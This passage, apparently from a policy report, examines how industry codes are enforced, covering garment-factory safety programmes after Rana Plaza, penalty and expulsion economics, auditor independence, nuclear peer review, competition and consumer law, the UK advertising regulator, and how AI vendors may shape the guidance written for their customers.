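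Another inspection company, Bureau Veritas, had audited a second factory in the building. The Clean Clothes Campaign, a network of labour rights groups, says that Bureau Veritas overlooked several obvious building violations. The campaign also describes an earlier case in Pakistan, where a fire at the Ali Enterprises factory killed at least 250 workers in 2012. Three weeks before the fire, the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, an international workplace standard, after auditors failed to notice glaring safety defects.

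### The Accord and the Alliance

After the Rana Plaza collapse, brands created two programmes to inspect and repair factories in Bangladesh. The Accord on Fire and Building Safety was a legally binding agreement between companies and unions, and unions could take a company to arbitration if it broke its promises. The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety belonged to companies alone. The Institute of Economic Affairs' *Bangladesh's garment workers and the problem of unintended consequences* puts the Accord's membership at 220 international companies and the Alliance's at 29 North American brands and retailers, including Walmart, Gap and Target. Together the two programmes covered thousands of factories.

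Both differed from an ordinary brand code in ways that address the problems Kuruvilla describes. They covered one country and a narrow set of hazards. Brands that shared a supplier made the same demands of it, so the supplier could not easily ignore one customer and rely on the others. Companies in the Accord also had to keep buying from Bangladesh while the agreement ran, which gave factory owners more confidence that repairs would pay off.

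Kuruvilla, Li and Jackson call both the Accord and the Alliance remarkably successful on fire and building safety. If so, legal force was not essential, because the Alliance had no binding agreement with unions. But the two programmes ran at the same time in the same country, under intense public scrutiny. The Alliance's members knew that critics would compare them with the Accord, and they might have done less if the Accord had not existed. The best argument for a binding agreement is that it still gives unions a way to hold companies to their promises after public attention fades.

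The Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank, says multinationals also moved operations out of Bangladesh after the disaster. Some may have, but the industry did not collapse. Garments made up 83 percent of the country's exports in 2017, according to VoxEU, and provided more than 4 million jobs.

### A randomised trial of safety committees

The Alliance also made possible a much better test than any study of chemical or forestry codes. In 2013 Bangladesh changed its labour law to require factories to have safety committees of workers and managers. The Alliance decided to enforce this rule among its suppliers, and the economist Laura Boudreau arranged for it to start with a randomly chosen group. Because the factories did not choose when to take part, selection effects cannot easily explain the results.

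Boudreau studied 84 garment factories in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024). The Alliance enforced the rule in 41 of them through a six-month programme, and the other 43 served as the comparison. Compliance with the law improved significantly in the 41 factories. Measures of physical safety and workers' awareness of safety also improved, by an amount Boudreau describes as small but statistically significant.

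The committees did not reduce wages, employment or labour productivity. This answers a common objection to safety rules, at least for a measure as inexpensive as a committee. We cannot tell from the trial whether replacing a factory's wiring or strengthening its columns would reduce wages, employment or productivity.

Factories differed widely around the average result. Boudreau found that the well-managed ones improved most, while the badly managed ones did not improve at all and their workers reported lower job satisfaction. A badly run factory may have set up a committee because its customers insisted, but lacked managers who could act on what the committee said. Outside pressure worked only where the factory had some capacity to respond. This fits the earlier finding from Nike that monitoring worked better when suppliers also got practical help.

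The trial tested what happens when companies enforce an existing law, whereas most codes ask for something that nobody else enforces. All 84 factories also supplied large Western buyers that were already watching them closely. The same programme might have a larger effect in factories that nobody had yet pressed to improve, or no effect where buyers had less influence.

### Why safety improved more than pay

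Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2020), in *The Effect of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers*, studied how the reforms after Rana Plaza affected garment workers. The reforms included a higher minimum wage as well as safety audits. Working conditions improved. Women's wages rose at first but fell in the longer run, and so did the likelihood of having a formal contract.

Safer workplaces did not bring lasting wage increases. Factories may have held down pay to recover the cost of repairs, and inflation could also have eroded the new minimum wage. The study measures the reforms together, so it cannot show how much of the change came from the Accord or the Alliance.

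One reason for the difference is cost. A supplier buys a fire door once, but it has to fund a wage increase from every later order, and it may lose customers to cheaper rivals if it raises pay alone. Most large factories also make clothes for several brands, so an extra payment from one brand would do little for workers who spend much of their time on other brands' clothes.

The legal minimum wage is also far below a living wage, which would cover a family's basic needs. In Bangladesh, wages would have to rise by 223 percent to reach a low estimate of a living wage and by 428 percent to reach the highest, according to Kuruvilla, Li and Jackson. In Cambodia, the increases would be 193 and 509 percent. Codes that require only the legal minimum are therefore easy to follow, and brands have rarely paid enough to meet the more ambitious ones.

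Recent reporting on Nike suggests that this has changed little. Nike had published figures showing that its suppliers paid an average of 1.9 times the minimum wage. In 2025 the news organisation ProPublica obtained pay records for 3,720 workers at Y&W Garment, a supplier in Cambodia, where the minimum wage is roughly a dollar an hour. Only 41 of them, about 1 percent, earned 1.9 times that wage, even with bonuses, according to Longreads (2025). Nike replied that its figure was a global average and that variations were natural, according to *Nike is moving jobs to low wage regions of Indonesia* (2026), a ProPublica investigation reprinted in ScheerPost.

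Evidence from one factory cannot disprove a global average. But Nike has also said that two-thirds of its key suppliers paid above living-wage benchmarks in 2022, and outsiders cannot check this because Nike did not name the suppliers. Jason Judd, who directs Cornell's Global Labor Institute, told ProPublica that living-wage pledges like Nike's are so flexible that they mean almost nothing. Nike's code gives workers a right to pay that meets their basic needs and leaves some money over, but it does not explicitly require suppliers to pay that amount. An auditor can check whether a building has a second staircase much more easily than whether a factory is making progress towards an undefined wage.

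### Why workers gained little freedom to organise

Most codes include the right to form a union, but Kuruvilla, Li and Jackson found the most disappointing results for this right. Leading clothing brands buy mainly from countries whose laws and institutions give unions little support. Auditors rarely record violations of the right, despite substantial evidence that employers routinely break it. Workers who fear for their jobs have good reason not to mention a union to an auditor whom managers have led into the factory.

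Managers also have more reason to resist unions than safety measures. A factory owner who installs sprinklers keeps control of the factory, but one who accepts a union has to negotiate over pay and hours from then on. Brands also have less to gain from protecting unions than from making buildings safe. A collapsed factory with their labels in the rubble makes headlines around the world, but the dismissal of a union organiser seldom does.

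Yet unions may make the rest of a code work. In data from Better Work, a factory programme run by the ILO and the International Finance Corporation, factories with unions and collective bargaining complied significantly better with every part of the code. This may partly be a selection effect, but workers are in the factory every day and know when the payroll is false, so they have a clear advantage over an auditor who visits for two days.

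Improvements can also depend on continued outside support. In Lesotho, workers gained more of a voice while Better Work operated there, but the gains disappeared after the programme left.

Brands can write precise rules on unions, as sportswear brands did in Indonesia. After campaigners published a report on workers' rights before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the brands began talks that led to a protocol with Indonesian unions and suppliers. It required the brands' direct suppliers to adopt rules against unfair treatment of unions and gave union representatives time off for their duties. Like the Accord, the protocol followed public pressure on named companies and had unions as parties.

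## Can an association verify and punish its own members?

To enforce a code, a trade association must find out what its members actually do and penalize breaches by more than members save by committing them. Its budget comes from the firms it would have to punish, and it can't withdraw orders from them, as a clothing brand can from a factory that breaks its code. Few associations have enforced a code alone. Where enforcement has clearly worked, a regulator or an important customer has usually imposed much of the penalty.

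### How large the penalty has to be

In the invented industry of fifty equal firms, a member that secretly drops the 200,000-euro safeguard comes out 180,000 euros ahead. Suppose that members have to pay for the safeguard every year. If the association catches the firm with probability p and imposes a penalty of F, the firm expects to lose p × F. Cheating stops paying when

p × F ≥ 180,000 euros.

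| Chance of detection (p) | Smallest penalty that works (F), in euros |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,800,000 |
| 30% | 600,000 |
| 60% | 300,000 |
| 90% | 200,000 |

If the chance of detection is 30 percent, the penalty must be three times the cost of the safeguard to deter a member from skipping it. This assumes that managers weigh costs and risks rationally. A smaller penalty may deter a chief executive who fears bad press, while one who believes that nobody checks will ignore a penalty of any size.

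Few associations could collect 600,000 euros from a member. Fines are likely to worry competition authorities, according to Lenox, and a firm can escape any punishment by leaving the programme. A member would resign rather than pay a fine larger than its membership is worth, so the value of membership limits the penalties an association can impose.

### What expulsion costs a firm

Expulsion costs a firm less than the full value of its membership, because an expelled firm no longer has to follow the code. If membership brings benefits worth 210,000 euros a year after fees and the safeguard costs 180,000, a member that pays for the safeguard would lose only 30,000 euros a year by being expelled. At an interest rate of 5 percent, that is equivalent to losing 600,000 euros today. With a 30 percent chance of detection, the expected loss is 180,000 euros, which equals the amount a firm saves by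 skipping the safeguard for a year. Membership worth 210,000 euros a year is therefore just enough to deter cheating at that detection rate.

The economists van 't Veld and Kotchen (2010), in *Green Clubs*, derive a general condition for codes whose only penalty is permanent expulsion. In this example, the yearly benefit R that remains after a member has paid for the safeguard must satisfy

R ≥ (1 − δ) × (1 − p)/p × 180,000 euros,

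where δ is the value today of one euro received next year. With 5 percent interest and a 30 percent chance of detection, R must be at least 20,000 euros. This is less than 30,000 because their inspectors arrive at the start of the year, before a cheating firm has saved anything.

Ordinary membership may well be worth too little to meet either condition. According to Nash, American trade associations offer benefits such as lobbying, training, market information and group discounts. Firms that don't join still benefit from much of the lobbying. A signatory that left Britain's insurance claims code would lose the use of a free logo.

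Expulsion hurts a firm more if customers hear about it. In van 't Veld and Kotchen's model, when consumers cannot see expulsions and anyone may join, firms keep joining in order to cheat until the logo means nothing. Consumers foresee this and trust the logo only if monitoring is perfect. When consumers can see expulsions, imperfect monitoring can be enough, because a wave of expulsions would destroy the logo's value, so firms that plan to cheat have no reason to join.

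### Did the threat of expulsion keep polluters out?

In *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003), Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash looked for this effect by comparing four American programmes, using data on more than 4,000 firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Nash describes how each programme worked around 2000.

| Programme | Checks on members | Strongest penalty in use |
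|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care (chemical makers) | Optional review, mostly by industry peers | Pressure from other members |
| Responsible Distribution Process (chemical distributors) | Compulsory third-party review | Expulsion |
| Sustainable Forestry Initiative (forest and paper companies) | Optional outside verification | Expulsion |
| Encouraging Environmental Excellence (textile makers) | No verification | Nothing stronger than peer pressure |

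In at least one programme, firms that polluted more were more likely to join, while in another, cleaner firms were more likely to join. The programmes that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members that did not comply, and the less successful programmes had no such history.

This fits the theory, but Lenox presents the link with expulsion as speculation. The comparison covers only four programmes, which differed in much besides their penalties. The textile makers' programme, for example, was optional for the association's members. Causation could also run the other way, because an association with few laggards can expel them without losing much income, whereas one that depends on laggards' fees cannot. The comparison also looks only at who joined, so it does not show whether any plant became cleaner.

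The chemical distributors' record also shows that associations find it easiest to punish members for failing to complete required checks. In 1992 their association suspended several companies for missing the deadline for a self-assessment, and all of them later complied and rejoined. It expelled three companies in 1995 for refusing to take part in a check of their written policies, and nine more after 1998 for refusing on-site reviews. When reviewers found poor management systems, the company had a year to correct them and had to pay for another review. By April 2000 only three of more than 120 reviewed companies had needed a second review.

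Punishing members for refusing inspection makes sense, because a member that can refuse has no chance of being caught. But the association kept the expelled companies' names secret, so customers could not punish them too.

The distributors accepted compulsory reviews because a single review spared them a separate audit from each supplier. Responsible Care required chemical makers to watch over the companies that handled their products, and many supply contracts let the makers audit distributors at will. A group of 18 chemical makers later paid for a second, tougher check at sites that handled particularly hazardous chemicals. The standard review might confirm that a distributor had a written procedure for unloading trucks, while the tougher one covered how its workers actually unloaded them.

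Nash thinks codes may work best when large, well-known companies enforce them on their trading partners, which she calls "lead industry regulation." In a study she cites, all 16 chemical companies interviewed had set up audits of their carriers, and a handful had stopped using distributors that fell short. Losing a supplier can put a distributor out of business, so it is a far larger penalty than losing membership in the association.

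### Who should choose and pay the inspector

A large penalty achieves little if inspectors don't report what they find. The best evidence on this comes from Gujarat, India, where the law required certain polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, much as many clothing suppliers do.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a randomised trial with the state's pollution regulator and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). The trial covered 473 plants over two years. For about half of them, the researchers changed the audit system in several ways at once. They assigned each plant an auditor by lottery and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements without warning the auditor. In the second year, auditors also earned more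 if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke. Independent measurements put the true share at 59 percent, so the auditors exposed at most about one offender in eight. In the fifty-firm example, a chance of detection that low would raise the necessary penalty to about 1.5 million euros.

Auditors in the reformed system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the heaviest polluters made most of the reduction. Because the researchers assigned plants at random, this is much stronger evidence than the similar finding from clothing audits. We cannot tell which of the changes mattered most, because they were all introduced together.

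An association could copy all of this without a change in the law by collecting the fees itself, assigning the auditors and having someone repeat a sample of their work. The chemical distributors did part of this by using one contractor for every on-site review, so no member could choose a lenient one. The Dutch insurers' association also leaves the auditing of its AI code to a separate body. But an association could not copy the Gujarat regulator's power to close a plant or have its electricity cut off, which gave managers good reason to care about an accurate report.

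### Why nuclear operators inspect one another

The most favourable case for self-regulation is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American electricity companies founded it in 1979, months after the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The political scientist Joseph Rees studied it in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a title that refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could close every plant.

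Every year or two, INPO sends each plant a team of specialists that includes experienced staff from other companies' plants. The team spends about two weeks watching operators at work and reviewing maintenance records, and INPO then grades the plant. It does not publish the grades, but it reveals them to the chief executives of all the companies at a closed meeting, where the executive responsible for a badly run plant has to face the others, whose businesses it endangers. The industry's insurer also charges higher premiums for plants with poor grades.

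These methods were not enough at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, where INPO criticised management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The owner's top executives left only after the shutdown, within months of a severe letter from INPO's president to the company's board.

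Rees considers the regulator essential to INPO's success. A company that ignored INPO could expect trouble from the regulator, which could stop it from operating, and the rest of the industry could tell INPO's staff to report it. The regulator lacked a large body of people who had run reactors and knew what careless operation looked like, and INPO provided one.

Plants had far fewer emergency shutdowns by the early 1990s than in 1980, and Rees gives INPO much of the credit. INPO's contribution is hard to isolate because every operator joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and because the regulator tightened its own rules after the same accident.

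The nuclear industry was also unusually suited to self-regulation. It had only a few dozen operators, and none could quietly leave INPO and keep operating. Most had a local monopoly and could pass the costs of safety on to their customers, so a careful company did not lose business to a careless one and could share its methods without helping a competitor. Insurers, by contrast, compete with one another, and large markets have hundreds or thousands of them. They cannot easily see how a rival uses its software. A wrongly rejected claim is also much less conspicuous than a reactor accident, and no insurer expects such a claim to shut down the whole industry.

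### What competition law allows

Competition law limits how rivals may enforce standards of conduct on one another. In the 1930s an American guild of dress designers refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of its members' designs, and it fined members that did not comply. The US Supreme Court ruled against the guild in 1941, even though the guild claimed to be protecting designers from piracy. An association of insurers that told its members to stop trading with a firm outside its AI code would risk a similar ruling.

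Expelling a member is legally safer. In a 1985 case about a buying cooperative for office-supply shops, the Supreme Court held that expulsion is not automatically illegal and is suspect mainly when the group has market power or controls something that firms need to compete. This creates a dilemma for associations, because expulsion carries the least legal risk when the expelled firm has little to lose. If customers refused to deal with non-members, expulsion would be a strong penalty, but the association would need fair procedures and a good justification.

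Regulators have become more open to self-regulation. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, recounts that officials came to recognise that they lacked both the resources and the expertise to fine-tune every market. Dutch competition officials waived restrictions on several voluntary environmental agreements because they judged the benefits large enough, according to research that van 't Veld and Kotchen cite. Lenox mentions a proposal to go further and let leading firms punish those outside a code, for example by charging them more for supplies. He also reports that some competition experts worry that leading firms can use self-regulation to drive out cheaper rivals. A strict AI code might force a small insurer out of the market with a requirement that large insurers could meet easily.

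### What consumer law adds

Consumer law can supply a penalty that the association lacks. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 prohibits a firm from falsely claiming to have signed a code and from displaying a quality mark without permission. Breaking a code after signing it can also count as misleading if the firm advertises that the code binds it, the promise is definite enough to verify and not merely aspirational, and the claim is likely to affect an average consumer's decision.

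Under this test, a code's wording affects whether a court can enforce it. The promise of high ethical standards in Britain's insurance claims code is probably too vague to enforce, but a court could establish whether an insurer had kept the code's promise to let claimants speak to a skilled human. Associations therefore have a reason to write vaguely if they want to protect members from lawsuits, and to be exact if they want outsiders to help enforce the code.

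Since April 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine firms up to 10 percent of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, without going to court first. A fine of that size could meet the penalty condition for most firms, even if detection is unlikely. But the authority has many other problems to pursue, and it may never look at an insurer's claims software.

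Regulators can also take legal action against the inspectors. TRUSTe, an American company, sold a privacy seal and told the public that it rechecked every certified website each year. In 2014 the FTC alleged that it had skipped more than 1,000 of these checks, and TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000.

### The advertising regulator as a model

Britain's advertising industry avoids the problem of members leaving by applying its codes to any business that advertises to people in the UK, whether or not it has joined anything. In 1961 the industry created the Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP), which writes the codes, and with it the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which applies them. Anyone can complain about an advertiser, and the ASA can rule against it.

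The ASA publishes its rulings and can ask media owners and online platforms to stop carrying an advertisement, but it cannot impose fines. Such requests can put pressure even on advertisers that ignore its rulings, because they need somewhere to place their advertisements. The ASA can also refer persistent offenders to public authorities such as trading standards officers or the Gambling Commission.

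The ASA no longer relies mainly on complaints to detect breaches. In 2025 its AI-based monitoring system scanned nearly 60 million online advertisements and passed suspicious ones to human experts, according to ASA and CAP's *Annual Report 2025*. Proactive work took up 45 percent of the regulator's resources by the end of that year, up from 5 percent in 2012. Businesses changed or withdrew 22,383 advertisements because of the ASA's work. If software makes breaches easier to find, a modest penalty can deter more firms.

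Compliance varies by type of advertising. In a trial that checked nearly 6,000 online advertisements for alcohol and related products, 96 percent appeared to follow the rules. But in a 2025 study of influencers, only 57 percent of their advertisements complied with the disclosure rules, and 34 percent had no label at all, even though the rule is simple and breaches are in public view. Compliance was 35 percent in 2021, so influencers seem to have improved considerably. However, the earlier study covered only Instagram, while the later one included TikTok, and neither shows what influencers would have done without the ASA.

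CAP has no separate rules for AI. The ASA confirms in its guidance that the existing rules apply in full however a business makes its advertisement, according to Global Advertising Lawyers Alliance's *ASA warns on AI generated content and deepfakes*. The ASA assessed a growing number of complaints about AI-generated content in 2025. Its rulings concern the harm an advertisement may do, and using AI is not itself a breach.

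The ASA found that a TikTok advertisement for SoulTalk, a chat app, objectified women and promoted harmful stereotypes. The advertisement used five AI-generated images of women. The company behind the app did not reply to the ASA, according to Gordons' *ASA ruling on mobile app* (2026).

In another case, the ASA found no evidence that boots sold under the name Henry's Boots were handmade by "Henry", or that the business was closing down as it claimed. The law firm Osborne Clarke sees the ruling as a sign that the ASA is paying attention to AI in advertising. The ASA had to issue the ruling against "person(s) unknown" because the advertisements gave no address for the seller.

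Other recent rulings are about AI products or very lifelike video, and it is less clear that AI made the advertisements. Wiggin's *AI robotic dog ad ruled misleading* reports that in March 2026 the ASA upheld 22 complaints about an advertisement claiming that a robot-dog toy behaved "exactly like a real puppy". The ASA also banned a YouTube advertisement for PixVideo, an AI video maker, that implied the app could create nude images of women. The company said the app could not do this, according to Scottish Legal News' *UK watchdog bans AI advert which ‘objectified and sexualised’ women*.

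Bad publicity has little effect on a seller that nobody can identify or that does not answer letters, so the ASA depends on platforms to remove such sellers' ads. It has been developing principles with the platforms and expected to formalise them in 2026. Established brands and agencies, the firms that join trade associations, have more to lose from a published ruling.

The ASA's independence also depends on money from the industry it regulates. Its chief executive, Guy Parker, called its future funding a challenge to solve in 2026 and warned that advertisers and platforms could not take their stake in self-regulation for granted.

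Other deployers could adopt a complaints body that covers every firm, including those outside the association. The monitoring would be harder to copy because anyone can collect advertisements, but an insurer's claims records stay inside the company unless the insurer agrees to an inspection or a law requires one.

### Starting with a warning

Elinor Ostrom found that long-lasting communities of fishers, herders and farmers rarely began with a severe punishment. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she describes graduated sanctions, which are small for a first offence and grow if the person repeats it. Some offenders have made a mistake or faced an emergency, and a heavy penalty would make them resent the rules. A small one still shows them that someone noticed, and reassures everybody else that cheats get caught. Ostrom thought people were willing to follow a rule as long as they believed others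 did too.

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite developed a similar idea for government in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They picture enforcement as a pyramid. Most cases end at the base, where the regulator persuades a firm to comply. If that fails, the regulator moves up to warnings, fines and finally revoking the firm's licence. They argue that persuasion works better when the firm knows it could lose its licence. INPO's inspectors could rely on conversation and embarrassment partly because the federal regulator could close a plant. An association without such support can do nothing worse than expel a member, so a firm that does not value its membership has nothing to fear from the association's penalties.

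Leniency also lets firms profit from deliberate violations. Suppose that in the fifty-firm example the first penalty is only a warning, after which the association watches the firm closely enough to make it comply. With a 30 percent chance of detection each year, a calculating firm can expect to skip the safeguard for about 3.3 years before the warning comes, gaining about 600,000 euros. A warning therefore does little to stop a firm that planned to ignore the code, though it is enough for one that misunderstood it.

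AI deployers will probably often misunderstand what a code requires, and an association that expelled inexperienced firms for a first failure would lose the members it could help most. Expulsion for a first offense makes sense only when a firm refuses an inspection or falsifies records. Firms do not do these things through lack of expertise, and no other penalty can work if they go unpunished.

### When strict rules drive members away

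Associations need members, and strict rules can drive some away, as happened when the American forestry association made its code compulsory. Coglianese and Nash, in *Government Clubs*, describe the same tension in voluntary programmes run by the US Environmental Protection Agency. The public benefit depends on both how many members a programme has and how much it requires of them, and raising one tends to lower the other.

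The harm from these departures depends on what the firms would have done as members. In the fifty-firm example, twenty members that all buy the safeguard protect the industry better than forty-five members of which only ten buy it. If the departing firms were never going to follow the code, the association has lost only their fees. The loss is more serious if they were slowly improving with the association's help, or if the association can't afford inspections without their fees.

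Having fewer members can make expulsion a stronger threat. Van 't Veld and Kotchen assume that a logo becomes less valuable to each member once too many firms have it. In their model, a smaller, more selective association can deter cheating with less monitoring because each firm has more to lose.

How harshly an association should punish its members also depends on what it wants from its code. If the code is meant to advise firms that are new to AI, the association should try to keep as many of them as possible, so harsh penalties would defeat its purpose. But when an association offers the public a logo as a reason to trust members' use of AI, a member that ignores the code is misleading customers under the association's name. In the Tuck School article, Andrew King says direct penalties for non-compliance are the most important condition for effective self-regulation. He adds that effective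 programmes use the power of campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline members, because competition law may forbid an association to do it alone.

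## Do AI vendors shape the guidance written for their customers?

An association can strictly enforce its code without affecting the vendor that caused the problem. For example, a code might require insurers to review every claim their fraud software flags, but not to ask the vendor how often the software is wrong. Every insurer could then comply without the vendor changing the software.

Vendors therefore have a stake in what their customers' codes contain, and some have helped to write them. The best-documented case is hiring guidance from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), an American non-profit. *Best Practices for AI and Workplace Assessment Technologies* (Gray and Rice, 2026) lists experts from four software companies as contributors. However, no public evidence shows what those companies changed in the text, and the hiring guidance places greater demands on vendors than the advertising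 guides do.

### How a vendor can influence a code

Many associations admit both buyers and sellers of AI. The IAB's more than 700 members include technology firms that sell and deliver digital advertising, according to TechIntelPro. Britain's Advertising Association represents technology companies as well as advertisers, and its *About Us* page lists executives from Google, Meta, TikTok, Snap and Pinterest on its council of more than forty people.

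An association's members pay it fees, so it has a reason not to upset the largest members. Michael Barnett examined this problem in *One Voice, But Whose Voice?* (2013). An association claims to speak for its whole industry, but its members want different things, and its activity may follow the concerns of the dominant firms. If AI vendors and their customers belong to the same association, the dominant firms may be the vendors.

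A vendor with a seat on a drafting group has more direct influence, because it can propose or object to wording before outsiders see a draft. IAB Australia's working group on AI includes Google and Microsoft alongside advertising agencies, according to Mediaweek.

Vendors also know more about the technology than their customers do. ISBA's *The Marketer's Framework for AI-Enabled Content Creation* (2026), from the association of British advertisers, cites a 2025 survey in which 46 percent of advertisers had not begun any training in AI skills. A committee of marketers or claims managers may have to rely on a vendor to tell them which tests are feasible, and perhaps nobody else present can judge whether the vendor is right.

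Finally, a code can make certain products the easiest way to comply. The IAB's framework uses C2PA for its metadata, an open standard for recording how a file was made and edited. Creative software can add much of this record automatically when a file is exported. According to the IAB, companies including Google, Meta and OpenAI are building the standard into their systems. Any company may use it, so advertisers aren't tied to one supplier, but they have a reason to prefer tools that support it. The IAB acknowledges that few companies have adopted C2PA so far and that people have found ways around it.

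### What a vendor could gain

Vendors gain most from a code that places duties on the user instead of the seller. In a hypothetical example, a vendor has sold the same fraud-detection software to 200 insurers. The vendor could test it thoroughly for bias for 500,000 euros, or each insurer could test its own copy for 20,000 euros, a total of 4 million.

| Invented example: who must test the software | Cost to the vendor | Cost to the 200 insurers | Total |
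|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor | €500,000 | €0 | €500,000 |
| Each insurer | €0 | €4,000,000 | €4,000,000 |

If the code assigns testing to insurers, the vendor saves half a million euros, but the industry as a whole spends eight times as much. Even if the vendor ran the test itself and passed on the full cost, each insurer would pay only 2,500 euros.

The two kinds of test are not interchangeable, though. Some problems will appear only in a local test, because the vendor cannot know which threshold an insurer will choose or who the insurer's customers are. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed placing responsibility on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. By that standard, the vendor should check its training data, and the insurer should check its threshold and how it treats claimants.

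A duty on deployers does not necessarily show vendor influence. The IAB's rule that advertisers are responsible for labelling suits the platforms that carry the advertisements, but it is also reasonable, since the advertiser usually knows best how it made the advertisement. There is more reason to suspect vendor influence when a code gives deployers a duty they cannot carry out without information that the vendor is free to withhold.

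Vendors may also want to limit their legal liability. Workday, one of the companies that contributed to FPF's guidance, is defending a lawsuit that Derek Mobley brought in 2023 after employers using its software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. Mobley alleges that the software discriminated by race, age and disability, which Workday denies. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. Guidance that made employers alone responsible for discrimination would suit Workday, but Gray and Rice hold that both vendors and employers must comply with discrimination law and should test for bias.

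A respected guide can also help vendors sell. In a discussion published by the payroll company ADP, which contributed to FPF's first edition, a speaker said that companies able to comply could show potential clients how well placed they were.

### How voluntary guidance can come to define compliance

Even a guide without penalties may eventually affect what the law requires. The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that when a law is vague, firms work out their own ways of complying, professionals spread these from firm to firm, and judges come to accept them as what the law demands.

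*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman et al., 2011) examined a random sample of 1,024 opinions in US federal employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges became more likely to infer from structures such as grievance procedures that an employer had treated people fairly, so a procedure that did nothing for workers could still protect the employer in court. Judges were most likely to make this inference when the person suing had little power.

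Edelman studied employers rather than vendors. In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), the legal scholar Ari Waldman extended the argument to companies that buy software to help them comply with privacy law. The software's designers have to decide what the law's vague terms mean, so customers get the vendor's interpretation along with the software.

AI guidance could follow the same path. FPF wrote its guidance for policymakers as well as practitioners, and Workday's *Putting Trust First* presents it as a framework to help "policymakers and employers". If judges came to treat a completed impact assessment as evidence that hiring software was fair, the companies that helped decide what the assessment includes would have helped define fairness, whether or not the assessment protected applicants.

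### Who wrote the guides

The Advertising Association led the drafting of its guide, with expertise from a working group, according to the Online Advertising Taskforce (2026), the joint government and industry body behind the project. The group included industry leaders, government officials and the ASA, according to the Alliance of Independent Agencies, which publicised the guide. The Advertising Association's chief executive, Stephen Woodford, chaired the group. It had agreed a membership list by May 2025, but the taskforce's minutes do not name the members. TechUK, a trade association for technology companies, has a seat on the parent taskforce.

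Google and Meta had links to the association through its council. According to the ASA, they also support a separate taskforce on its future funding and have provided interim money, which gives them some financial influence in advertising self-regulation. But there is no evidence that either company worked on the guide.

The IAB thanks seven members of its working group by name. Two worked for the IAB, and the others came from the agency Digitas, the publisher Condé Nast, the data company Acxiom, the measurement company Comscore, and Warner Bros. Discovery. None came from a developer of leading AI models. The IAB says technology platforms also took part, as Digiday reported during the drafting, but it does not name them. The earlier *AI in Advertising Primer* (2024), an explanatory document from the IAB's technical affiliate, IAB Tech Lab, credits one contributor from Google and two from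 Meta.

ISBA wrote its framework with a consultancy, Responsible Marketing Advisory. Three of the four listed authors work for the consultancy, and members of ISBA's AI committee contributed through a workshop. No AI vendor appears among the authors, but the consultancy has its own interest because the framework's advice, even if sound, creates work for consultants. The consultancy introduces itself as an expert in designing "new marketing operating models". The framework's conclusion advises companies to design such models, and the last page invites them to contact the authors for help.

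The American hospital guidance drew on a broader range of groups. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit that clinicians founded, announced their partnership in June 2025, according to the Joint Commission (2025), and issued guidance that year. Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* describes a meeting with groups from across the industry, a survey of accredited hospitals and a review of existing frameworks. CHAI also brought practices it had developed over three years with health systems, technology providers, start-ups and patient groups. CHAI says it has nearly 3,000 member organisations of these kinds. Vendors therefore contributed to the material behind the guidance, though the published text does not identify which ones.

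CHAI and the Joint Commission also recommend their own products in the guidance, which directs hospitals to CHAI's form for collecting information from vendors and to the Joint Commission's framework for health data. In 2026 CHAI published more detailed playbooks and the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certificate for hospitals, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. An organization that sets standards can therefore gain from a code much as a software company can.

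The record is clearest for FPF, which gets part of its funding from companies but is not a trade association. Gray and Rice of FPF wrote the 2026 edition with experts from Dayforce, LinkedIn, UKG and Workday. The general counsel of Beamery, another hiring-software company, commented on earlier drafts. FPF released the first edition in 2023 with ADP, Indeed, LinkedIn and Workday, and Workday called that edition the result of a "yearlong partnership". All these companies sell software or services to employers.

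The advertising and hospital guides do not identify who paid for the drafting. Member companies can also contribute substantial staff time that never appears as funding.

### What the guides ask of vendors

How far a guide protects a deployer that buys AI depends partly on whether it tells the deployer to test the product itself, obtain the vendor's test results, include audit rights or liability terms in the contract, and be ready to stop using the product.

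| Guide | Test the product itself | Obtain the vendor's test results | Audit rights or liability terms | Be ready to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising Association | Yes, including for bias | Not specified, but examine the vendor's safeguards | None | Consider suspending it if harm is imminent |
| IAB | No | No | Contract terms on disclosing AI use only | No |
| ISBA | Run a pilot first | Not specified, but carry out due diligence | Ask where liability lies | No |
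| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | Yes, on local data where appropriate | Yes, including on bias | Audit rights over data use only | No explicit rule |
| Gray and Rice | Yes, in proportion to the risk | Yes, with performance measures | Seek contractual assurances on bias testing | Example of an employer pausing a tool |

The IAB's row is nearly empty mainly because its framework covers how to label advertisements, not how to choose software. The other rows are easier to compare, though a hospital buying diagnostic software needs more protection than a retailer generating product images.

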